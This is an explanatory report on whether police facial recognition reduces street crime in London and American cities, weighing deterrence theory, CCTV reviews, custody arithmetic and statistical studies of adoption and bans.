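# Whether facial recognition reduces street crime

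## How police use facial recognition and how it could affect street crime

Facial recognition software measures how similar two pictures of faces are. Police use it in two main ways. In live facial recognition, the software compares every face that passes a camera with a watchlist, a set of pictures of people police are looking for that day, and alerts nearby officers to possible matches. In retrospective facial recognition, staff search a database of known people for the face of an unknown person pictured in connection with a crime. Britain is one of Europe's leading adopters of live facial recognition, according to The Star's *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026), and London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) leads the other British forces. Retrospective searching is older and more widespread. Every force in England and Wales does it,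 and in its factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, reported more than 25,000 searches a month on the shared Police National Database.

Establishing whether facial recognition reduces street crime (robbery, assault, theft from the person and similar offences in public places) is harder than establishing whether it leads to arrests. Police forces and ministers usually cite arrests, such as the over 1,300 that the Home Office counts from live deployments in London between January 2024 and September 2025. But an arrest figure doesn't show whether officers would have found the same person a week later without a camera, whether that person was still committing crimes, or whether robberies in the area went up or down. Measuring the effect on crime requires an estimate of what would have happened without the technology.

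The Home Office's guide for the public, also called *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), describes a concert where police put a facial recognition van outside the venue. They afterwards received no reports of stolen phones, where they would normally expect around 220. They arrested one person, who was carrying a tool for removing SIM cards. One arrest can hardly account for 220 fewer thefts, so if the drop was real, most of it came from thieves who stayed away or held back. But it is hard to attribute the drop to the camera. The 220 is an average for such concerts, and the guide doesn't include how much the number varies. There was also no matching concert with the same officers and warning signs but no camera. The thieves may also have worked another venue that night. Criminologists call it displacement when crime moves to another place, time or type instead of disappearing.

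The UK government's *Government Response to the Justice and Home Affairs Committee's letter*, addressed to a House of Lords committee, argues that comparing arrests with the number of faces scanned cannot show the value of live facial recognition, because the technology also disrupts and deters crime. That is fair, but it makes the case for the technology depend on a measured fall in crime. In December 2025 the Home Office said its national evaluation of the effect on crime outcomes was still under way.

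### From a face to a score

Live and retrospective systems both start by finding a face in an image, extracting its features and expressing them as a set of numbers called a biometric template. Searches compare these templates rather than the images. *Terminology*, published by the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, explains that each algorithm has its own kind of template, so a force that changes its algorithm has to regenerate every template from the original images.

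The software then compares two templates and produces a similarity score, with a higher score meaning a closer likeness. The scale is the vendor's own, so a score of 0.64 does not mean a 64 per cent chance that the two pictures show the same person. In a live system the police also set a threshold, the score above which the system raises an alert. A higher threshold flags fewer people by mistake but misses more wanted people. NEC's NeoFace, the software that the Met and South Wales Police use, has a default threshold of 0.6, according to the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023). The Met set it at 0.64 for its 2026 deployments.

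The system compares each passing face with every image on the watchlist, so a longer list makes it more likely to find a wanted person and, as Mansfield notes, to pick out the wrong person.

### A live deployment

A deployment is one period, usually a few hours, in which live facial recognition runs at one place with officers present. A senior officer, normally a superintendent or above, authorises it. Most of the Met's deployments are at what the force calls crime hotspots. *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (Garbett, 2026), written by a Green Party member of the London Assembly who wants the Met to stop using the technology, quotes the force's definition of a hotspot. It is an area roughly 300 to 500 metres across that is in the top quarter of its police district for its crime rate, or for how fast that rate is rising. When police choose a place because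 crime there is at a peak, crime will often fall afterwards whatever they do, so a later drop doesn't by itself show that the deployment worked.

Next, officers compile the watchlist. The College of Policing's *Watchlist* guidance allows images of people wanted by the courts, suspects, people barred from the place by bail conditions or court orders, and missing people at risk. By exception, it also allows images of victims and witnesses. Officers should load the list no more than 24 hours before the start, and they delete it afterwards. The Met describes its lists as bespoke, but Garbett suspects that the force keeps one base list and adds names to it. The Met's own log, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), gives some support to this. On 13 January 2026 the force scanned faces against 16,935 watchlist entries in Tottenham, north London, and 16,923 in Victoria, central London. Their similar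 length does not prove that the lists contained the same names, but two lists drawn up separately for different places would be unlikely to differ by only 12 entries. A list of people wanted across the whole city will produce arrests anywhere with enough passers-by, but it does not specifically target the people who rob or steal in that street.

The cameras sit on a van or a lamppost, and signs warn the public. The system can recognise faces only inside a "zone of recognition", which is smaller than the camera's view, and it may miss people who look down or are hidden behind someone taller. If a face matches nobody, the system deletes its template at once. If a score passes the threshold, officers nearby receive both pictures, compare them and decide whether to approach the person. If they do, they talk to the person and make checks. An arrest needs reasonable grounds, as it would without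 a camera.

The deployment in Victoria lasted 4 hours and 24 minutes. The cameras scanned an estimated 14,385 faces, and the system made about 240 million comparisons with the watchlist. It raised 13 alerts, and officers confirmed that all 13 identified the right person. They arrested seven people, recorded another outcome for two and took no action against four. A correct alert does not always lead to an arrest. Some people are on the watchlist because they live under court conditions, for instance, and officers who stop them may find that they are complying.

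### A retrospective search

A retrospective search starts with a crime and a picture, perhaps from a shop's CCTV, a doorbell, a dashcam or a witness's phone. Under the Metropolitan Police's *Retrospective Facial Recognition* policy, staff must first exhaust less intrusive ways of identifying the person, such as asking local officers, unless these are unworkable or the case is urgent. A trained user then uploads the image and selects the suspect's face. The software turns the face into a template and scores it against a library of custody photographs, which police take of people they have detained.

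The search returns a ranked list of candidates. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), an evaluation of the software behind the Police National Database, describes two settings that shape the list, the number of candidates returned and the minimum score for inclusion. The evaluation assumed up to 200 candidates. The Met's system applied no minimum score when Mansfield tested it. If the offender is not in the library, a search with no minimum score still returns the closest faces, and the user has to reject them all.

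If the user thinks that one candidate is the same person, the investigating officer receives a report. The Met's policy describes this as an intelligence lead that does not meet the legal standard for identification evidence. To support a case, the investigator has to find other evidence linking the person to the crime. The process can still be quick. In one of the Home Office's examples, a man followed a woman off a bus and attacked her. Police matched CCTV footage of him to a custody photograph taken 14 years earlier and arrested him within 48 hours.

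The method fails if nobody filmed the offender's face, or if the offender is not in the library. According to the Met's policy, there is little point in searching custody images for someone police have never detained. But the national library holds more than 19 million custody images, according to Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing*, which reports that police also search passport and immigration databases. If a search finds nobody, the Met can keep the picture in an "unsolved crime cache" and run later searches against it, which may show that the same unknown face appears in several robberies.

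In a hybrid method called operator-initiated facial recognition, an officer photographs someone during an encounter and checks the picture on a phone. This helps identify people who refuse to give their names, but it is of little use when the suspect has already left the scene.

### Known suspects and unknown ones

Live facial recognition finds people whom the police have already identified and want to locate. It does not identify who committed an unsolved crime. If a stranger snatches a phone outside a station and the police have no name for him, he will not be on any watchlist for that theft. If he walks past a live camera the next morning, the system will scan his face, find no match and delete the template. A retrospective search may identify him if a camera caught his face and the police have held him before.

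In its early facial recognition systems, South Wales Police called the live mode "Locate" and the search of old crime-scene images "Identify", according to *How facial recognition technology aids police*, an article in The Conversation by researchers who evaluated the project.

The uses of live and retrospective facial recognition can overlap. A phone thief who is already wanted for something else could be arrested after a live camera match, without anyone connecting him to the phone theft. Police can also use the two systems in sequence. If a retrospective search identifies a suspect but officers can't find him at home, they can add his custody photograph to the next live watchlist. The College's guidance doesn't limit watchlists to custody images, so officers could in principle add a CCTV still of an unknown thief without running a retrospective search first, but The Star reports that CCTV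 images are not accurate enough for the Met's live system.

### From trials to fixed cameras

The Met first tried live facial recognition at the Notting Hill Carnival in 2016. *Live facial recognition*, a College of Policing article by Roberts, a South Wales inspector, instead dates the first police use in England and Wales to the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff. In January 2020 the Met announced that it would move from trials to regular operations, with watchlists of up to 2,500 people (Thompson, *MPS announces operational use of live facial recognition*, 2020). It began in Stratford, east London, that February. Garbett counts three Met deployments in 2020, none in 2021, six in 2022, 23 in 2023, 180 in 2024 and 231 in 2025. Other forces followed, and by November 2025 thirteen had used the technology. Ten new vans went into service in August 2025, and in January 2026 the government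 promised 40 more. In October 2025 the Met began a pilot in Croydon, south London, with cameras fixed to street furniture instead of vans. In June 2026 it announced that it would extend fixed cameras to the West End and Soho by the end of the year (Police Professional, *MPS plans static LFR rollout in the West End*, 2026).

### Three routes to less crime

Facial recognition could lower street crime by solving more cases, by taking offenders off the street or by putting people off offending.

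Retrospective searches are the main way facial recognition helps police solve cases. The usual measure is the clearance rate, the share of recorded crimes that police count as solved, usually by arrest or charge. A search raises this rate only if it identifies someone detectives would otherwise have missed. If they would have found the suspect anyway, the search only saves time, though that may be worthwhile. Finding a suspect by traditional methods might take two weeks or more, compared with hours or minutes with the software, according to the Home Office guide. Solving a robbery matters to the victim and to justice, but it reduces future robberies only if the robber goes into custody or if others notice that robbers now get caught.

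Custody prevents crime through what criminologists call incapacitation: the person who would have committed it is locked up. Sir Mark Rowley, the head of the Met, makes a claim of this kind in the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, where he says that the technology is removing thousands of dangerous and wanted offenders from London's streets. How much crime this prevents depends on four quantities, which one can multiply together:

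crimes prevented = arrests × share held in custody × extra years in custody × street crimes per person per year at liberty

The "extra" time is the time the person would have been free if no camera had spotted them. In an invented example, police make 1,000 arrests, half of the people arrested are held for three extra months each, and each of them would otherwise have committed ten street crimes a year. The arrests would then prevent 1,250 crimes. If the same people would have committed only one street crime every two years, the arrests would prevent about 60. A deployment log records the number of arrests but not the other three quantities. The formula also assumes that nobody takes the detained offender's place, which is doubtful where thieves work in groups or steal phones to order.

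Deterrence prevents crime by making people expect to be caught. It needs no arrests, so it could in theory be the largest of the three effects, and it leaves the least trace in police records. Would-be offenders have to know about the cameras and believe that they raise the risk. A thief unknown to the police who understood how a live system works would have less to fear from the camera than from the officers beside it, though he may well not make that distinction. He would also have to stay deterred after the van has gone. Even the fixed cameras run only during deployments, with officers present, Computer Weekly reports. The Met used live facial recognition most often in 2026 on North End in Croydon, where the durations in the force's log add up to roughly 110 hours between January and mid-October, less than 2 per cent of the time.

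## What deterrence theory and studies of ordinary cameras predict

Economists usually predict how offenders respond to policing with a model that Gary Becker of the University of Chicago published in 1968. As Becker (1974) sets it out in *Crime and Punishment*, a person commits an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from spending the same time and effort on something else. In its simplest form, a crime is worth committing when

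gain > chance of capture × penalty

Becker's full version allows for attitudes to risk. Let Y be what the offender gets from the crime (including any thrill), f the punishment expressed as a sum of money, p the chance of conviction, and U the value the person places on an outcome. The expected value of the crime is then

EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

Raising either p or f lowers this value, so the model predicts fewer offences. Becker lists fingerprinting and wiretapping among the technologies that make it cheaper to catch and convict people. Facial recognition would fit on the same list. If it works, it raises p without changing f.

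For someone indifferent to risk, a 10 per cent rise in the chance of capture has the same effect as a 10 per cent rise in the severity of punishment. Judges have long believed that the chance of capture matters more, and Becker shows that this would be true if offenders on balance enjoy risk. Nagin, a criminologist at Carnegie Mellon University, offers another explanation in *Deterrence*, his review of the evidence. Someone who is arrested can lose their job or their family's respect whatever the court later decides, and these losses depend on getting caught rather than on the length of the sentence.

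The evidence that the certainty of punishment deters crime more than its severity is fairly strong. In Florida, penalties rise sharply at 18, but researchers found almost no drop in offending at that birthday. By contrast, when German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in September 1944, robbery and other street crimes rose sharply, while fraud changed less. Chalfin and McCrary's review of the economics research, *Criminal Deterrence* (2017), likewise found considerable evidence that crime responds to police, but far less that it responds to the severity of sanctions.

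But most of this evidence concerns police whom offenders can see. Nagin calls officers "sentinels" when their presence prevents a crime and "apprehension agents" when they catch someone after one. He thinks police deter crime mainly as sentinels, and finds only limited evidence that catching offenders deters others. Facial recognition mainly helps officers catch people. In a live deployment, however, those officers are also visible on the street, so crime could fall nearby even if the software never raised an alert.

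### What one more charge in a hundred robberies would do

The chance of a charge for robbery is low. According to the Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2025 to 2026* (2026), 6.2 per cent of the personal robberies that police recorded in the year to March 2026 had led to a charge or summons when the figures came out. (The rate for all robberies was 10.5 per cent, because robberies of businesses lead to charges more often.)

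Suppose the penalty for a robber who is charged is equivalent to 12 months in custody, a robber who is not charged faces no penalty, and robbers know the true charge rate. The expected penalty for one robbery is 0.062 × 365, or about 23 days. If facial recognition raises the charge rate by one percentage point, to 7.2 per cent, the expected penalty becomes about 26 days. The 12-month figure is invented, but the expected penalty would rise by 16 per cent with any other figure too. To get the same rise at the current charge rate, courts would have to lengthen the penalty to almost 14 months.

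A repeat offender's chance of being charged at least once rises with each robbery. Someone who commits ten robberies in a year, each with an independent 6.2 per cent chance of a charge, has a 47 per cent chance of at least one charge. At 7.2 per cent per robbery, the chance is 53 per cent.

The fall in robbery would depend on how strongly robbers react. Becker cites estimates from American states that a 1 per cent rise in the chance of conviction generally reduced offences by less than 1 per cent. On that basis, a 16 per cent rise would reduce robberies by less than 16 per cent. But Nagin distrusts studies of that generation, partly because crime rates and the chance of punishment can each affect the other.

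Raising the charge rate by one percentage point would also be hard. Police closed 52.1 per cent of personal robberies without identifying a suspect. About 13 per cent of the rest had led to a charge, though some were still open. If police charged newly identified suspects at the same rate, facial recognition would have to identify a suspect in about 15 per cent of the cases that now close without one.

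### What an offender has to know and believe

Robbers are unlikely to know the charge rate. Tyler (2025) argues in *Perceptual Deterrence* that people respond to their own estimate of the chance of getting caught. To be deterred by facial recognition, an offender has to know about it, believe that it raises the risk, and think of it before the crime.

Beliefs could make the effect larger than the arithmetic suggests. People tend to overestimate the likelihood of rare events. Mapping Ignorance's *Crime deterrence* (2017) draws on work by Durlauf and Nagin to explain that, as a result, even a small change in belief may alter behaviour a lot when people think capture very unlikely. News of a few arrests might then deter more robbers than a one-point rise in the charge rate would justify. But a change in belief doesn't always change behaviour. In one American study that Nagin reviews, young men's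 estimates of their risk of jail for car theft rose by an average of 5.2 percentage points once they were old enough for adult courts, but there was no convincing evidence that they offended less. The study concerned jail rather than capture, so it does not contradict the certainty finding. Tyler judges that deterrence works but is a costly way to achieve minor gains in compliance.

An offender who understood the technology would react differently to live and retrospective facial recognition. A live camera makes the street risky for someone on a watchlist whether or not he robs anyone there. His sensible response is to avoid that street, but he could still rob people elsewhere. A retrospective search makes the robbery itself riskier, at least for a robber whose picture the police already hold.

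Masks weaken both retrospective and live facial recognition. To defeat a retrospective search, a robber has to hide his face during the crime and on the way to and from it. To avoid a live match, he would have to hide it whenever he might pass a camera, which is a nuisance and may attract nearby officers' attention. He may find it easier to avoid the live deployment altogether, since police put up signs and the cameras run for only a few hours.

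Offenders deterred from one crime may also switch to another, as Taliaferro (2025) points out in *Facing the Facts*, an undergraduate thesis at the University of Virginia that applies Becker's model to facial recognition. A street robber might start breaking into parked cars at night, for example. Robbery would fall, but the public would benefit less than the robbery figures suggested.

*Crime place policy and politics* (2024) examined 17 systematic reviews of measures aimed at particular places and concluded that these measures do not substantially push crime into neighbouring areas. It also found that measures involving police generally had larger effects than changes to the physical surroundings.

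The closest parallel to a live deployment comes from Fortaleza in Brazil, where police carried out highly visible crackdowns on short stretches of street for between 30 minutes and 8 hours, at nearly random times and places. According to *Is Crime Displacement Inevitable?* (2025), the average crackdown cut violent crime by 35 per cent, mainly by deterring offenders rather than by taking them into custody. Crime didn't move to nearby areas or to later hours, but the effect ended when the police left. If live facial recognition works the same way, a van could reduce crime for an afternoon but not the next day. The effect may also be weaker where police return to the same place repeatedly, because the Fortaleza tactic relied on offenders not knowing where police would appear next.

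### What the reviews of CCTV found

Researchers have studied ordinary surveillance cameras for far longer than facial recognition. In a 2007 review of 44 evaluations, Welsh and Farrington found that crime fell by 16 per cent in areas with cameras compared with similar areas without them. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Video Surveillance of Public Places*, the review found that crime fell by 51 per cent in car parks, but that effects elsewhere were small and not statistically significant, meaning chance could plausibly account for them.

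The Swedish National Council for Crime Prevention, which had published the 2007 review, later commissioned an update, *CCTV and Crime Prevention* (Piza, Welsh and colleagues, 2018), which brought the number of studies to 80. The journal version, *CCTV surveillance for crime prevention* (Piza, Welsh and colleagues, 2019), pools 76 evaluations. Each evaluation had to measure crime before and after the cameras were installed, both in the area with cameras and in a control area, and each area had to have had at least 20 crimes beforehand.

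The pooled effect was a ratio of 1.14, which means that crime in the control areas ended up 14 per cent higher, relative to the camera areas, than if both had changed at the same rate. Equivalently, crime in the camera areas was about 12 per cent lower than expected. The College of Policing's *Closed-circuit television (CCTV)* rounds the effect to 13 per cent. Gaffney, Jolliffe and White (2023), in *CCTV Toolkit technical report*, convert the same ratio by another method and get 10 per cent.

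Car parks again did much better than town centres:

| Setting | Evaluations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Car parks | 8 | 37% fall |
| Residential areas | 16 | 12% fall |
| Town and city centres | 33 | No statistically significant effect overall |
| Housing complexes | 10 | Significant falls in 2 evaluations |
| Public transport | 4 | No significant effect in any evaluation |

For street crime, the town-centre result matters more than the average. Seven of those 33 evaluations reported a fall and three reported a rise. The type of crime matters too. Vehicle crime and property crime each fell by 14 per cent, but the 29 evaluations that measured violent crime showed no significant effect. The best estimate was a fall of about 4 per cent, and Gaffney and colleagues report a range of uncertainty from a fall of about 14 per cent to a rise of about 5 per cent. The College's summary gives no separate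 figure for robbery, which combines theft with violence.

The results also depended on how police and councils ran the cameras. Crime fell by 15 per cent where staff watched the pictures live, while cameras that only recorded had no significant effect. Crime fell by 34 per cent in schemes that combined cameras with several other measures, such as better lighting and fencing. The effect of cameras on their own fell just short of significance. Piza and colleagues therefore advise against using CCTV as a stand-alone measure, and recommend aiming it at vehicle and property crime.

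Displacement appeared in only six of the 50 studies that could detect it. In 15 studies crime also fell in neighbouring areas without cameras, perhaps because offenders didn't know exactly where the cameras stopped.

Assessors disagree about how far to trust these averages. The College rates the evidence on overall crime reduction "very strong". Gaffney and colleagues rate the review "low" on a standard checklist, partly because Piza and colleagues did not assess the risk of bias in the individual studies. They also note that results varied so widely that an average is a poor guide to what any one scheme will do. The second criticism is more serious for facial recognition, because a van in a shopping street has little in common with a camera in a car park.

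Stricter studies cast doubt on the contrast between car parks and streets. A 2017 review by Alexandrie included only seven studies, all randomised experiments or natural experiments, in which outside events determine where cameras go. These designs are less biased by authorities' choice to put cameras where crime levels are already unusual. The review reported that cameras reduced crime, mostly property crime, by 24 to 28 per cent in public streets and urban subway stations but had no effect in parking facilities. But the seven studies covered at least five types of place, so only a few were of streets. They give reason to doubt that street cameras never work, but they do not prove that street cameras cut crime by a quarter.

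In *Can place-based crime prevention impacts be sustained over long durations?*, Piza and three co-authors (2025) compared camera areas in Newark, New Jersey, with statistically matched areas elsewhere over 11 years. Car theft fell significantly only in the third and fourth years, and the effect later faded. Robbery may have moved nearby in the first two years, but that result was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). The delayed drop in car theft suggests that offenders may need years to learn that cameras raise their risk.

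### How far the findings apply to facial recognition

Live facial recognition has some of the features associated with larger effects in the CCTV studies: staff respond to it in real time, officers stand close by, and signs tell people about it. But a van that leaves after a few hours gives offenders less time to learn about the risk, and less reason to change their habits, than ordinary CCTV does. The evaluations that Piza and colleagues pooled measured crime over an average of 17 months, and the cameras usually stayed in place throughout.

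The 13 per cent average is also the wrong forecast for most places that adopt facial recognition. It comes from comparing areas that gained cameras with areas that did not, but London's shopping streets already have CCTV. Facial recognition there adds only the ability to recognise people, and none of the CCTV averages measures the effect of that addition.

Whether facial recognition adds anything to ordinary cameras depends on why those cameras work. If thieves avoid cameras because they fear being identified, software that makes identification more likely should deter them further. If crime falls because guards respond quickly, or because lighting was improved at the same time, recognition will add little. The College lists seven possible mechanisms, including a higher risk of capture and more careful behaviour by the public, but notes that the reviews tested none of them.

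Cameras can also distort the crime figures. One of the reviews the College summarises found that reporting and recording of crime increased in some areas after cameras went up. If live facial recognition has the same effect, recorded crime could stay level or rise while actual crime falls.

### How much crime custody could prevent

Custody could prevent crime without deterring anyone, and filling in the earlier formula for incapacitation gives a rough idea of how much. Suppose that police arrest 300 people, that all of them spend six months in custody which they would otherwise have spent at liberty, that each would have committed ten offences a year, and that nobody takes their place. The number of offences avoided is

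300 × 0.5 × 10 = 1,500

For comparison, the Met records roughly 32,000 robberies a year in London, an estimate based on the Home Office bulletin. The bulletin lists 29,669 business robberies in England and Wales. The charge rates for business, personal and all robberies imply that business robberies were about a third of the total, so there were around 86,000 robberies overall. The Met records 37.1 per cent of them.

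If all 1,500 avoided offences were robberies, they would equal just under 5 per cent of London's annual total of robberies. That is a very generous assumption, because watchlists include people wanted for many other things. If one in ten were robberies, the share would be about 0.5 per cent. The 1,500 offences would be about 0.2 per cent of all London crimes with a direct victim, excluding fraud. This assumes that London's share of the 4.4 million or so such crimes recorded by police in England and Wales matches its share of the population, about 15 per cent, which gives some 660,000 crimes. The Office for National Statistics cautions that police figures do not capture all crimes, so they would miss part of even this small fall.

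These assumptions mostly favour the technology. If half of those arrested were held for three extra months each, as in the earlier example, offences avoided would fall from 1,500 to 375. Custody may not improve later behaviour either. Nagin and his co-authors concluded that prison has no effect on later offending, or makes it slightly worse, compared with punishments in the community.

The assumption of ten offences a year could be too low, however. If the 300 were prolific phone thieves who would each have stolen 50 phones a year, their six months in custody would prevent 7,500 thefts. The number of arrests needed to cut London's robberies by a tenth through custody alone also depends on how often the people arrested would have offended. Police would need about 640 arrests a year if each person would otherwise have committed ten robberies a year, and about 6,400 if each would have committed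 one.

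## Statistical comparisons of cities with and without the technology

Crime often rises or falls in many cities at once. Between 2019 and 2025, residential burglaries fell by 45 per cent and larcenies (thefts without force or a break-in) fell by 20 per cent in the large American cities covered by the Council on Criminal Justice's *Crime Trends in U.S. Cities*. If one of those cities had introduced facial recognition in 2020, its police could have credited the technology with a fall that was happening elsewhere too. Researchers therefore compare cities that use facial recognition with cities that do not.

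The usual method is difference-in-differences. Suppose that one city adopts facial recognition and another does not, and that robberies per 100,000 people change as follows:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| City that adopts facial recognition | 200 | 160 | −40 |
| Comparison city | 150 | 130 | −20 |

The comparison city's rate fell by 20 without the technology. The method assumes that the adopting city's rate would also have fallen by 20, to 180. It fell to 160 instead, so the estimated effect is

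(160 − 200) − (130 − 150) = −20

That is 11 per cent below the expected rate. A simple before-and-after comparison would have shown a fall of 20 per cent.

The comparison assumes that the two cities' crime rates would have changed in step if neither had adopted the technology, even if they started at different levels. Researchers can check this "parallel trends assumption" only in part, by seeing whether the rates moved together before the adoption, but not whether they would have continued to. The estimate also depends on whether "in step" means the same fall in the rate or the same percentage fall. If it means the same percentage fall, the adopting city's expected rate without the technology was about 173, and the estimated effect is only 8 per cent.

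When many cities adopt a technology in different years, researchers usually fit an equation to all of them together:

crime rate = city effect + year effect + β × adopted + error

The city effect accounts for permanent differences between cities, and the year effect accounts for changes that all cities share. "Adopted" is 1 once a city has the technology and 0 before, so β is the estimated effect of having it.

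### 268 American cities from 1997 to 2020

Thaddeus Johnson, a criminologist at Georgia State University and former police officer, and his colleagues applied a method of this kind to 268 American cities. In *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (2025), published in the journal *Cities*, they report that homicide and felony violence fell after police adopted facial recognition. Felony violence is serious violent crime, which in American statistics usually includes robbery. The falls were larger in cities that adopted the technology earlier, and they suggest that the benefits grow over time. Tests of the parallel trends assumption supported the results. The abstract does not give the size of the changes.

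This is the best statistical evidence that facial recognition reduces crime, because it covers many cities over a long period and checks their trends before adoption. However, it covers violence and does not show whether street thefts fell too. Violence could also have fallen after adoption for several reasons other than the technology.

Police often ask for new technology when crime is high, which can distort these comparisons. In 2022 New Orleans police urged the city council to repeal a ban on facial recognition. Homicide reports there had risen by 67 per cent over two years compared with the two years before, according to Carrier Management (2022). If crime falls after a city adopts the technology at such a time, some of the fall might have happened anyway, as with deployments at crime hotspots. If crime is still rising when the city adopts it, the comparison may hide a real benefit.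 A test of earlier trends can reveal a long rise in crime but may miss a sudden spike.

Research on China has the same problem. Beraja and colleagues found that local governments there bought more facial recognition after political unrest, and that unrest then declined. Taliaferro cites their work as evidence that the technology can change behaviour. But people deciding whether to join a protest under an authoritarian government face very different risks from those a street robber faces in Boston.

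Cities may also adopt other measures at about the same time as facial recognition. Thaddeus Johnson and Natasha Johnson write in an opinion article that New York and Los Angeles combine the technology with street cameras and number plate readers. New York also sent extra officers to high-crime areas in the middle of the study period. In *The Effects of Local Police Surges on Crime and Arrests*, MacDonald, Fagan and Geller (2016) compared those areas with other parts of the same police precincts between 2004 and 2012, and found that the surges were associated with fewer robberies, assaults and violent felonies. City effects account only for permanent differences between cities, and year effects only for changes shared by all of them, so neither can remove the influence of a temporary programme in one city. Unless researchers measure the programme separately, some of its benefit can be attributed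 to facial recognition.

Moreover, knowing that a police force has facial recognition tells us little about how much it uses it. Detroit's police have had it since 2017, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. BridgeDetroit reports that they ran 28 searches in 2024 and nine in 2025. The 2025 figure was 91 per cent lower than the 2023 figure, which implies about 100 searches in 2023. Only two of the nine searches in 2025 concerned robberies. The equation above would count Detroit as an adopter, with a value of 1, in all three years.

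New Orleans lifted its ban on facial recognition in 2022. In the nine months of figures the city reported afterward, police used the technology 13 times and made no arrests as a result, according to Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police*. The software suggested an identity in five cases, two of them incorrectly.

These examples are from after the period that Johnson's group studied, but earlier use is no easier to trace. *Surveillance Technologies and Constitutional Law* cites a count of at least 292 local police departments using facial recognition by September 2021, and notes that some agencies are unsure whether or how they use it. A study may therefore count some users as non-users, or date their adoption wrongly. If such mistakes are random, they usually make a real effect look smaller, and would not normally create the appearance of a fall in violence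 where there was none. But if many adopters ran as few searches as New Orleans, the searches could hardly have reduced violence across a whole city by putting offenders in custody. For the technology to have had that effect, offenders would have had to believe that police used it far more than they did.

The larger falls in crime among early adopters may have occurred because police became better at using the software or because the software improved. But the first departments to buy it may also have had the most money for other measures, and they started with the least accurate systems.

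Comparisons can also mislead when cities adopt the technology at different times. Suppose that City A adopts first and the effect builds up, so that its crime rate falls by five points every year. City B adopts later, and the technology lowers its rate by five points in the first year. If researchers compare the two cities in that year, the technology seems to have done nothing, because both rates fell by the same amount. If the effect in City A were instead wearing off and its crime rate were climbing back, the same comparison would make the technology look better than it was. Equations with city and year effects can include comparisons like these. Newer methods, such as one that Callaway and Sant'Anna published in 2021, avoid using earlier adopters as a comparison group.

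The Johnsons have become more positive about the technology. Their May 2023 article in Scientific American, *Police Facial Recognition Technology Can't Tell Black People Apart*, said there was "no solid evidence" that it improved crime control. In their later opinion article they say their research shows that responsible use "saves lives". That is too strong a conclusion to draw from an association between adoption and lower violence. RAND, an American research organisation, is more cautious. Its report *Practical Approach to Regulating the Use of Facial Recognition by Law Enforcement* (2025) states that the benefits "have yet to be measured and weighed" against the risks.

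### Bans in Massachusetts

Police rarely announce when they start using facial recognition, but bans have public dates, so some researchers study what happens to crime after a ban. If the technology had been reducing crime, crime should rise once police can no longer use it.

Taliaferro compared eight Massachusetts cities and towns that passed bans between June 2019 and December 2021 with others in the state that did not. The full sample included 293 municipalities, with crime data from 2017 to 2023. The table shows some of the results, in crimes per 100,000 people a month. A positive change means that crime rose after a ban, relative to the other municipalities. The 95 per cent interval is the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data.

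| Offence | Average rate | Estimated change after a ban | 95% interval | Interval as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 3.30 | −0.019 | −1.073 to 1.035 | −33% to +31% |
| Aggravated assault | 15.83 | −1.070 | −5.121 to 2.981 | −32% to +19% |
| Simple assault | 37.76 | 0.002 | −5.213 to 5.217 | −14% to +14% |
| Theft from a vehicle | 12.53 | 0.519 | −3.709 to 4.747 | −30% to +38% |
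| Vehicle theft | 8.00 | −0.449 | −1.441 to 0.543 | −18% to +7% |
| Vandalism | 27.84 | 4.235 | −0.731 to 9.201 | −3% to +33% |

The best estimate of the effect on robbery is almost exactly zero, but the true effect could be anywhere from a fall of about a third to a rise of about a third. The estimate for pickpocketing is even less informative, because its interval spans more than two and a half times the average rate.

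Taliaferro's study includes only eight municipalities with bans, too few to support the argument that if facial recognition reduced crime, "we would see a significant shift" after the bans. The reviews of ordinary cameras found that crime fell by about 12 per cent on average, and an effect of that size on robbery would fall well inside Taliaferro's interval. A study like this would need about ten times as many bans to narrow the interval to 10 per cent either way, because precision improves only with the square root of the number of bans. Such a study is unlikely soon, since Biometric Update counts five new municipal bans in the United States in 2021 and none in 2022 or 2023.

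Vandalism is the only offence in the main comparison that comes close to a clear result. It rose after bans, but the rise is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level, weaker than the usual 5 per cent standard. Taliaferro tested 11 offences, so about one would be expected to pass the 10 per cent test by chance. Boston passed its ban in June 2020, during the protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd. Taliaferro notes that people sometimes damage property as a political act, so local politics could also have influenced both the ban and the vandalism.

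The ban may have changed nothing in half of the eight places. Police could send pictures to the state's driving licence agency for a facial recognition search, and the American Civil Liberties Union obtained records of their requests. The records show use in Boston, Brookline, Cambridge and Somerville, but none in Easthampton, Northampton, Springfield or Worcester. The records do not cover everything, so police in the last four places may have used other systems. If they used none, their bans could not have affected crime by taking the technology away, and the average effect over all eight places would be roughly half the effect in the four that did use it. The data would then be compatible with a rise or fall in robbery of roughly two-thirds in the four places that used the technology.

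The dates of the bans are also uncertain. Taliaferro gives one list for the Massachusetts comparison and another for a separate analysis of cities across the country, and the lists disagree on six of the eight Massachusetts bans. Some dates differ by a few days, but Cambridge's ban is dated January 2020 in one list and June 2020 in the other. Springfield's is dated February 2021 and February 2020. If Springfield's later date is correct, an analysis that uses the earlier one counts almost a year before the ban as time under it.

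By either list, four of the eight bans came after the pandemic reached the United States, and the other four came less than a year before. Most of the comparison group consists of smaller places, including resort towns and villages, where the pandemic may have affected crime differently than in Boston. Taliaferro shows that property crime followed similar trends in the two groups up to June 2019, but the trends could still have diverged in 2020. Some of Taliaferro's analyses use data only up to March 2020 to avoid the pandemic, which leaves only four places with bans and little time to observe them afterwards.

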